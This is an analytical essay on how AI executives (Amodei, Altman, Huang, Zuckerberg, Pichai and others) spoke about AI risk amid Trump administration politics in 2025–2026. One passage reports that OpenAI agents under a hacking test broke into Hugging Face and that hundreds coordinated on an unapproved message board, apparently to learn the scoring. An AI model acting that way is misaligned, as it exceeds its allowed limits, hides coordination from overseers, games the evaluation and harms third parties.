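Asked later about AI agents that work for weeks on their own, Nadella described practical precautions, including setting aside computing power for alignment research and keeping agents inside closed environments. These precautions are sensible for a company selling office software. But legal liability does little about a system that has already escaped its owner, or about an owner who doesn't care about lawsuits. In 2023 Nadella had said he was not at all worried about human-level AI, so if anything he conceded a little more in 2025.

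In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company's systems had begun improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight", but he hardly discussed the dangers. In the AI section of his April letter to shareholders, Jassy warned only that businesses without AI "will not be competitive".

In Paris in June, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said about AI, and accused him of thinking the technology so scary that only Anthropic should build it. He said developers who wanted safety should work openly instead of building AI "in a dark room" and then vouching for it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic should build AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic (Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost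 everything*).

### Talk of jobs and talk of rules

Executives openly predicted that AI would replace workers, even though Vance had told them in Paris that they missed the point on this subject, which suggests they were not afraid to contradict him. In June Jassy told hundreds of thousands of Amazon employees that generative AI was, in Del Rey's words, coming for their jobs (*Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*, 2025). Pichai spoke of "societal disruption" and said that no job was safe, including his own (Burleigh, 2025). Suleyman expected AI to threaten work in human resources, marketing and project management first, and later the work of paralegals and junior accountants. He told The National (2025) that the theory that new jobs will replace old ones "just isn't true in the long term".

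The executives had commercial reasons to say this. Predicting that AI will do the work of expensive employees also describes what the product is for, and Jassy had costs to cut. Whatever their reasons, they said it despite the vice president's displeasure.

The pattern on regulation fits political caution better. Hassabis and Suleyman both said, in general terms, that the technology needed rules, while Pichai, Nadella, Jassy and Huang did not ask for any in the statements above. But commercial motives would also explain this difference, since the four chief executives would have had to explain to shareholders what the rules cost.

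### Chief executives and their research heads

At both Google and Microsoft, the executive who dealt with the White House said less about catastrophe than the one who ran the research. Pichai sat behind Trump's family at the inauguration, and he and Nadella went to Mar-a-Lago and to the September dinner. Fear of annoying Trump would explain the difference.

The difference is older than Trump's second term. Hassabis and Suleyman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but their present bosses did not. Perrigo recalls that Hassabis told TIME in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". The jobs of chief executive and research head also attract different people and reward different talk. A chief executive has to reassure investors, while a research head has to recruit scientists, many of whom worry about safety. Suleyman's essay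 ended with an invitation to apply for jobs on his team.

Suleyman's message also suited Microsoft's customers. Albergotti points out that businesses hesitate to use AI for important work because it behaves unpredictably. They would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability, so promising AI "fully under the control of humans" helps Microsoft sell its products and is also good safety policy. Albergotti still thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine, because Suleyman was talking about the subject long before ChatGPT made it fashionable.

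The companies also let these men speak, which matters because a board that seriously feared retaliation for safety talk would first have asked its best-known scientists to be careful. Hassabis gave his interviews to outlets that people in Washington read. But the arrangement may also have been convenient for Google, which got credit with worried researchers through Hassabis and goodwill from Trump through Pichai. Outsiders can't tell whether Google planned this division of labor or fell into it.

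### Annual reports and technical papers

Executives can leave awkward subjects out of a speech, but the law requires American public companies to describe the most significant risks to their business or their shares in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). False or incomplete reports can lead to fines, shareholder lawsuits and even criminal charges. If companies had privately decided that AI was safer than they thought in 2023, the warnings in these reports should have shrunk.

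*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section of their annual reports rose from 4 percent in the reports for 2020 to 43 percent in those for 2024, with a sevenfold increase between 2022 and 2024 alone. The researchers searched more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They checked a random sample of 385 matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI. They collected the reports on April 1, 2025. Companies whose financial year ends in December generally file in the first months of the next year, so many of the newest warnings date from Trump's first weeks back in office.

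The companies mostly described modest risks. Legal and competitive dangers came up most often in the 444 sentences that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely, though companies also mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many of the passages were generic. More than a quarter of all companies discussed AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business, which suggests that lawyers were adding a standard paragraph. The SEC had also been pressing for fuller disclosure since the Biden administration. Research on climate change and cybersecurity has found that companies tend to play down such risks until a regulator pushes them, so part of the growth in AI warnings may reflect the SEC's demands rather than new concern.

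In its compulsory annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft told investors that poor AI practices could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society" and that people may need to review systems that act on their own. It also listed biased data as a risk, a year into a political campaign against that sort of language. But the passage on AI risks did not mention losing control of a superintelligence, the danger that Suleyman described a few months later in a voluntary essay on the company's website.

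The SEC asks about dangers to the company and its shares, so securities lawyers have little reason to mention human extinction. The reports show that companies kept disclosing ordinary harms from AI after the president changed, but they can't show what anyone at Microsoft believed about catastrophe.

In April 2025, two months after Pichai's speech in Paris, researchers at Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They thought such intelligence could arrive by 2030 and warned of threats that might "permanently destroy humanity", according to Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. Google would not have published this under its own name if it had wanted to hide its fears from the administration. The company evidently still took the danger seriously, but its chief executive chose not to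 talk about it in speeches.

OpenAI shows the same division between departments. A prominent figure in AI safety told Zeff (2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*) that a split was growing between OpenAI's researchers, who often publish reports on AI risks, and its government affairs team. That team lobbied against a California safety bill in 2025, saying it preferred uniform federal rules. Altman's Senate testimony that May was part of the company's work with governments.

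### The pledges to pause

Several AI developers had voluntarily pledged to pause development if their models came close to specified levels of danger. These pledges were more definite than anything in a speech, because outsiders could compare them with what the companies later did.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to seven outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers, who called this "moving the goalposts", graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The industry did worst on "existential safety", which includes preparations against losing control of a very capable system.

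The institute has campaigned for years for strong action on catastrophic risk, and it chose reviewers who share its concerns, so the low grades partly reflect their views. Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the method penalizes developers who publish their models for others to adapt. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' views because it concerns promises that companies made and then changed.

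It is doubtful that the companies weakened their pledges to please Trump, because Anthropic weakened its commitments too, while it was quarreling with the administration and warning the public as loudly as ever. The rankings don't follow friendship with the president either. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Competition is a better explanation. A promise to stop is easy to make when the dangerous model is years away, but hard to keep when it is nearly finished and a rival has one too. That pressure would apply equally to Amodei and Zuckerberg, whatever each thinks about extinction. When Suleyman made such a promise in December 2025, he told Bloomberg that refusing to build a system that might run away was "kind of a novel position in the industry at the moment". Other companies had already taken a similar position and then retreated from it.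 Suleyman made his promise in an interview, with no published threshold for judging when Microsoft would have to stop.

Pichai said little about AI risk and Amodei said a great deal, but both led companies that loosened their commitments.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

Amodei tested how much an outspoken company head could say. In 2025 he put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs within five years and asked legislators to prepare. He had also warned for some time about biological weapons, cyberattacks and humanity losing control of systems smarter than itself.

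That autumn Anthropic went beyond warnings and endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which required large AI developers to report on safety. It was the only major AI laboratory to do so. The bill was a milder successor to one that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and he signed it in September 2025.

Then Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears, based on a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. On October 14 Sacks responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant frightening people to get laws that would burden startups with paperwork. In a second post he wrote that the company had consistently positioned itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Zeff, who had heard the speech, thought Clark sounded sincere and remarked that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government.

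Amodei replied to Sacks's post a week later in a public statement. He emphasized how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including most of the Action Plan, mentioned the company's work for the Defense Department, and noted that Senate Bill 53 spared smaller developers. That exemption is a fairly strong answer to Sacks, because a law that exempts startups is unlikely to crush them. The statement's tone also shows that even the most outspoken AI company wanted officials to see it as cooperative, though it didn't withdraw its warnings.

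For months, people who spoke openly faced mainly this kind of abuse. The people who worried most about retaliation that October worked for much smaller organizations. Many leaders of AI safety nonprofits would talk to Zeff only anonymously, and they had reason to fear a company as well as the government. OpenAI had sent subpoenas demanding documents to seven nonprofits that had criticized it. It said it wanted to know who was funding them and whether they had coordinated with Musk, who was suing it. A nonprofit with a dozen employees has much more to fear from a subpoena than Anthropic had from an angry post. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly objected to the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

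### The Pentagon dispute

The serious penalty came in early 2026, after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to amend its agreement so that the military could make "all lawful use" of the company's models, which would have prevented Anthropic from setting limits stricter than the law. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The administration then moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", and officials began working to phase out its models across the government over six months.

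The order of events suggests that the designation was punishment for turning down the Pentagon's terms, not for warning about AI. Amodei warned about extinction, bioweapons and unemployment throughout 2025, and Anthropic still had a Pentagon contract at the end of the year. The designation came after Anthropic refused the terms.

At Google, Hassabis also warned about loss of control, but the company had dropped the promise it made when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that the laboratory's technology would never serve military purposes. Hassabis defended the change to Perrigo, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that helping with cyber defense and biosecurity was "actually a moral duty". The administration did not call Google a supply chain risk. Apparently, a company could employ someone well known for warning about AI as long as it sold the military what it wanted. Google is an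 imperfect comparison, though, because its chief executive was also thanking Trump at a dinner while Hassabis gave interviews.

But the size of the penalty suggests that the contract wasn't the only reason for it. A customer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy from somebody else, but the administration tried to drive Anthropic out of the government altogether. Months earlier, one of the administration's leading AI advisers had called the company a foe because of an essay and a state law. Anthropic's lawsuit alleges that officials were punishing its public views. It seems most likely that the refusal provoked the designation and that earlier resentment made it harsher.

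The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. Anthropic's conditions were a safety policy written into a contract, and the company probably would not have insisted on them without believing its own warnings. The lesson for executives at other companies was that officials might tolerate general worries about AI but would not let a supplier act on them in ways that hindered the military.

The government also struggled to carry out the punishment. While some officials worked on removing Anthropic's models, others tried to give agencies more access to Mythos. Platformer called this position "nonsensical" because officials were helping agencies get around an obstacle the administration itself had created.

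Anthropic warned about catastrophe, lost the favor of the White House and still became one of the most valuable companies in the world. In September 2026 it was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Some people called its employees' talk of extinction "fear marketing", but the valuation doesn't prove that the warnings attracted customers. Businesses may have bought Claude because it was good at programming.

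Nobody knew this in 2025, when the other executives were deciding what to say. Not all of them ran companies like Anthropic, which had no antitrust case to settle with the Justice Department, had no factories in Asia whose goods Trump could tax, and bought chips rather than selling them to China. Cook and Huang could lose billions of dollars through a single decision on tariffs or export licenses, and neither had ever shown much wish to warn the public about catastrophe.

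## What executives said when the president called AI fears a hoax

In September 2026 Trump publicly attacked AI warnings, three months after signing an order that set up tests of how well AI models can hack. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development anyway. An executive following the White House's lead would have gone quiet about AI risk, especially while waiting for its decision on tariffs or export licenses. Huang and Zuckerberg took positions close to the president's, but both had held them before he spoke.

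### From a break-in to calls for a slowdown

The argument grew out of several incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

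In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). One of his colleagues then put the chance that AI would end humanity in the near future above 10 percent (Kobie, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*, 2026).

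On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay proposing a slowdown. Altman backed him within hours and Musk also agreed, according to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

They were asking for less than the six-month halt in training that the 2023 pause letter had demanded. Amodei wanted to slow the growth of models' capabilities, and had said he did not favor a complete halt. His proposals included international cooperation and independent evaluators who would check companies against common safety standards. At a conference three days later, he added that businesses were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value that existing AI could give them (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This was reassuring for his customers, because it meant they could keep finding new uses for Claude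 while Anthropic slowed down.

Altman's position had changed the most. In May 2025 he had told a Senate committee that prior approval of models would be disastrous. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that he now wanted American regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing. He had already argued for regulation in July, when the White House was cooperating with the companies on testing, but in September he had to do so against the president's stated wishes for the first time. His own company's agents had carried out the July attack, which gave him an obvious reason to change his mind, or at least to appear to.

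Amodei had more recent experience of what the government could do to his company. Besides the Pentagon's attempt to shut Anthropic out of federal work, the administration put export controls on the company's latest models in June, and Anthropic responded by closing all public access to them, according to Fortune (2026). The government later lifted the controls. Fear of such measures did not silence Amodei, though he had at least as much reason as anyone to feel it.

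### The president's reply

Trump rejected the calls almost immediately. On September 14, he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. He wrote on his social network that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

That same morning Trump telephoned Huang, who was being interviewed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where Sacks was one of the hosts. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that neither robots nor AI would take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax", as Stanciuc reported. He also said that resistance to AI benefited "political people" and perhaps China. He called data centers "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", and the crowd applauded.

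Trump's claim that AI fears were a hoax was a much stronger signal than executives had received in 2025. Both Vance's Paris speech and the Action Plan had left room for some safety worries. In May 2026 Trump had objected to a particular order on AI testing, which he then signed in a milder form. Now he was denying that the danger existed, so anyone who kept describing it was contradicting him personally.

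The following Saturday, the president announced an "AI Force", modeled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar", but he named no one to the post and gave no dates (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He repeated that he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

Congress offered the worried executives little help. House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response but did not control the agenda. Some members of both parties doubted that Congress could pass anything. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, asked whether it had balanced or even passed a budget, then added, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

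### Whether Huang called the fears a hoax

Journalists disagreed about what Huang had endorsed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees* presented him as agreeing that doomsayers were perpetrating a hoax, and quoted him telling Trump "you saw through all of that". But Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, wrote that Huang "did not adopt the word".

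Multiplayer.it's *Trump telefona a Jensen Huang durante la conferenza* (2026), an Italian report that draws on TechCrunch, gives the fullest version of the exchange. In it, Trump ends by saying that opponents of AI are helping China or political rivals, that "we" will not let this happen, and that it is a hoax. Huang's reply, translated back into English, is that the president is right and that they are not going to let that happen.

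Huang told Trump that he was right just after Trump had called the fears a hoax. But Huang's promise responded to Trump's sentence about stopping AI's opponents, and none of these reports quotes Huang as saying "hoax" himself. He agreed with Trump in general terms and didn't challenge the word. He was unlikely to do so during a live phone call with the president in front of an applauding crowd.

His other remarks that day were more independent and suggest that he was not simply trying to please Trump. He praised Coxon, the researcher who had started the panic, for having "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but advised any AI company that thought itself "out of control" to pause or slow down (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage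 call*).

### Whether Huang hardened his view afterwards

A few days later, CBS News released part of an interview in which Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Dina took this as a move toward the president's position, saying Huang had advised companies to pace themselves "weeks earlier", or in August according to the headline.

The dates are wrong. Scribner, writing on September 14, says the remark about pacing was made at the All-In Summit that day. Stanciuc, who writes for the same publication as Dina, gives the same place and date. The two statements were therefore made less than a week apart.

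They are also easier to reconcile than Dina suggests. Between them, on September 15, Huang said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". On CBS he said that the industry should go as fast as it could, "but not faster than we should". In all three places he left each company to decide whether to pause and opposed slowing the whole industry.

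He had already ruled out the catastrophe itself at least seven weeks before Trump's call. In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". He had been somewhat gentler in January, when he granted that pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things" and complained mainly that doom took up 90 percent of the discussion (PC Gamer). If his language did harden, it did so in the first half of 2026, while the White House was becoming more worried about AI.

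Nvidia's business is enough to explain Huang's position, because a slower AI industry might buy fewer chips. The company's shares fell 3.4 percent on the day of the call as investors worried about a slowdown in spending, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang had doubted for years that AI would cause a catastrophe, but he would also lose money if other people believed it would, and we can't tell from anything he said that September which reason explains his position.

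He was quick to suspect other people's motives. The week before the call, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that alarm about cybersecurity was good for cybersecurity companies: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". On CBS he said that the people predicting the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that they were really asking for relief from existing laws. He may have been thinking of antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, including agreements to slow down. That is a fair point about an industry-wide agreement, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

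### Zuckerberg's argument from the market

The day after Trump's call, Zuckerberg published a post on X opposing an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so developers already have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models behave as they should. He gave the example of Muse, an AI agent that Meta had held back over safety and security concerns before launching it that month. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.

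The argument works when the customer notices the fault and suffers from it. A business will soon get rid of an agent that deletes its files. But Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that attacked it, and a market that satisfies users does not necessarily protect anyone else. Some users are criminals, who would be satisfied with an agent that did exactly what they asked. OpenAI had the same commercial incentive as Meta, but its agents still broke into another company.

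In the same post, Zuckerberg said Meta was committing most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. A year earlier, he had announced with some pride that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves. He evidently thought readers now found self-improvement alarming, and he wanted to distance Meta from it even as he argued against a slowdown.

Zuckerberg would probably have said the same thing in September if Trump had stayed out of the argument. He had already argued against delays in August, and he had doubted for more than a decade that AI would cause a catastrophe. His post is easy to read as support for the president because it came so soon after the telephone call.

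### Pichai, Nadella and Jassy

The other big-tech executives kept out of the quarrel. In *'We can't stifle it'*, an Associated Press report from the end of the month, Kinnard (2026) names Amodei, Altman and Musk as the people who wanted to let safety measures catch up, and Huang and Zuckerberg as the ones who played down the concerns. She lists Pichai and Nadella only as guests at the White House. For Amazon, she names Bezos but not Jassy.

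Pichai spoke at the White House on September 29. He said that AI had "extraordinary benefits" and that "We have to make sure we are addressing the risks", and added that "the president has asked us as an industry to step up" (IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026)). Two weeks after Trump had called the fears a hoax, Pichai credited him with asking the industry to address the risks, but did not name any particular risk.

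Google may have been more sympathetic to those worried about AI than its chief executive sounded, since Altman had said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. In July, Hassabis, Google's head of research, had also proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Google was again leaving the more alarming talk to him.

Nadella and Jassy's silence is harder to interpret. The press coverage quotes neither man on the slowdown or the accord, but reporters had plenty of more outspoken executives to quote that month, and a cautious remark to employees or customers would not have made the news. Microsoft and Amazon also sell computing power to AI developers that were arguing with one another. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. A chief executive in that position might well leave public comment to his partners, whoever is president.

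### The accord of September 29

Trump brought the two sides together for lunch at the White House. He seated Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Vance, Bessent and Johnson also came. That day Trump and the company heads signed the 308-word White House Accord on Superintelligence. The administration had started to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the president was now describing a success story with a word that people had mostly used when they were worried about AI.

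*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers, apart from Trump, as Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and OpenAI's Brockman. Nobody from Microsoft, Amazon or Apple is on the list, although Microsoft's Nadella was at the lunch.

The companies agreed to do four things voluntarily:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" on the development of powerful models.
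2. Review their own risks internally.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Create a committee of the board of directors to examine the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Pichai compared this to the way large corporations check their finances. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, and executives who publish false accounts can go to prison. The accord created no enforceable standards and no regulator, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without establishing that the procedures were any good. Under Biden's order, developers had to send their test results to the government, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's board.

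Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but did not say what powers it would have. The companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to.

One sentence in the accord went further than Trump's own speeches: the signers agreed that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four steps into binding rules. The words "may" and "over time" commit nobody to anything. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle AI and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided all the regulation it needed, yet somebody had persuaded him to put his name to a sentence that allowed for more. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

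The executives who had wanted a slowdown did not get one. Amodei signed, then told reporters that AI "has very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Altman did not sign. He said on CNBC that day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, the company had stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns. Their conduct shows that an executive could court Trump and still warn about AI, as Amodei did in one afternoon.

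Some outside experts were unimpressed by the accord. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing", although his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced innovation and regulation. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that new generations of models arrive weeks apart (ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026)). According to the same report, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were hampering safety work. If they are right, the people best placed to tell a board that its controls have failed may be afraid of their employer.

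### The Paris Call and OpenAI's limits

In November, companies had a chance to support AI safety commitments without Trump. On November 9, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Macron had promoted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

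Microsoft's presence on the list counts a little against political alignment as an explanation, because the company backed an international statement with "safety" in its title that the American government had declined to join. But Microsoft risked very little by agreeing to something so loose. It also had a commercial reason to do so. It sells cloud services to foreign governments and businesses, and Smith had argued in January 2025 that such customers would choose American products partly for their safety. Google and Meta had foreign customers too, but stayed away. Their absence matched the White House's position, but both had been fighting European regulators for years and might have refused a French initiative under any president.

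On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

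Any such limit needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because this can add abilities without making the model better at predicting text. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI.

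The proposal shows that Altman did not drop the subject after Trump rejected it. He made his most specific suggestion for restraint eleven weeks after the call to Huang. But he proposed that developers agree among themselves, which fits the president's preference for self-policing better than the American regulation Altman had requested in September. He may have been adapting his remedy to what the White House would tolerate, or he may have decided that an agreement between companies was the only kind anyone could reach quickly.

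### How the explanations fare, company by company

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation accounts for what these eight men said or did not say between September and November.

| Executive | Position | Political alignment | Commercial motives | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Called for a slowdown | Poor | Uncertain | Good |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Backed a slowdown, then proposed limits | Poor | Fair | Fair |
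| Musk (xAI) | Backed a slowdown | Poor | Uncertain | Good |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Opposed a slowdown | Good | Good | Good |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Opposed a slowdown | Good | Good | Good |
| Pichai (Google) | Mentioned risks in general terms | Good | Good | Uncertain |
| Nadella (Microsoft) | Little on record; company signed the Paris Call | Fair | Good | Uncertain |
| Jassy (Amazon) | Little on record | Uncertain | Fair | Uncertain |

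Huang's and Zuckerberg's behavior fits every explanation, so it does little to show which is right. Altman is the most useful case because his earlier behavior looked very much like political accommodation. He had praised Trump, donated to the inauguration and dropped his request for licensing. If the simplest version of the political alignment explanation were right, he would have stopped warning about AI when the president turned hostile to warnings, but he did not. Musk's case is nearly as hard to reconcile with that explanation. He had spent more on Trump than anyone else in the industry, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, depends heavily on government contracts.

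Political alignment could still explain Altman's position if he was aligning himself with the politicians who might hold power next. The midterm elections were weeks away, and Democrats were demanding action, as were some Republicans, including Bannon and Hawley. But this stretches the explanation a long way, because if speaking against the president and agreeing with him both count as political alignment, nothing an executive says could disprove it.

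Conviction explains the September 2026 split better than it explains the reversals of 2025, because the industry had divided along much the same line in 2023, when Biden was president. All three men who called for a slowdown in 2026 had signed a warning in 2023. Altman and Amodei signed the statement on extinction, and Musk signed the pause letter. Huang, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella signed neither.

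The companies on either side of that line also have different kinds of business. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money from powerful models, so they get the blame when an agent misbehaves, and an agreed slowdown would protect their lead. Nvidia earns more when its customers race, while Meta and Google have enormous advertising businesses and can wait for public alarm to pass. Kobie notes that many experts suspected the developers of wanting to hold back challengers such as China. Neither account fully explains every company's position, since Google also develops some of the most capable models in the world but did not publicly join the call.

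Trump's position in September makes the industry influence explanation somewhat more plausible, because it resembled what Huang had been saying in July. Huang told Axios then that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence policy, and Axios described him as influential with the administration. The head of Andreessen Horowitz was by then advising the president on science and technology, and panelists at the firm's events in San Francisco that October praised the government's support for the industry. But nobody has reported what Huang told Trump in private, and Trump himself disliked regulation. Three of the industry's best-known leaders were also asking Trump for the opposite, so it makes little sense to say that "the industry" persuaded him.

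### Voters, lawsuits and share sales

Public opinion gave executives a reason to sound careful. Many Americans were afraid of AI, and opposition to data centers had spread through both parties. At the White House lunch, the companies agreed to spend more on local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs where they build. Voters' fears help explain this accord, since the companies wanted to be seen doing something. They explain Amodei's essay less well, because an executive who only wanted to calm voters would hardly tell them that the product might escape human control.

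Legal liability gave OpenAI reasons both to speak about AI risk and to stay quiet. After the July attack, the company could expect investigations and lawsuits, and a company that asks for rules may look more responsible to a judge. But a public warning can become evidence that the company knew about the danger. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A cautious lawyer would probably have told Altman to say less. Liability also does not explain why Amodei spoke first, since by his own account Anthropic had not had a "big, high-profile incident" of that kind.

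Some critics thought that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their manifestos to impress investors, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This is the most popular cynical explanation. A warning that a product may become too powerful implies that it is very powerful. A slowdown that every competitor observed would also save the companies a good deal of money.

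American technology shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay because investors feared that spending on AI would slow down. They did not react as though they had heard a sales pitch, and Anthropic and OpenAI needed those same investors to believe in rapid growth. Amodei had also been giving similar warnings long before he had any shares to sell to the public. Altman has been less consistent, so it is easier to suspect him of making a sales pitch. A better test will be whether he keeps asking for limits once OpenAI has shareholders who would lose money from them.
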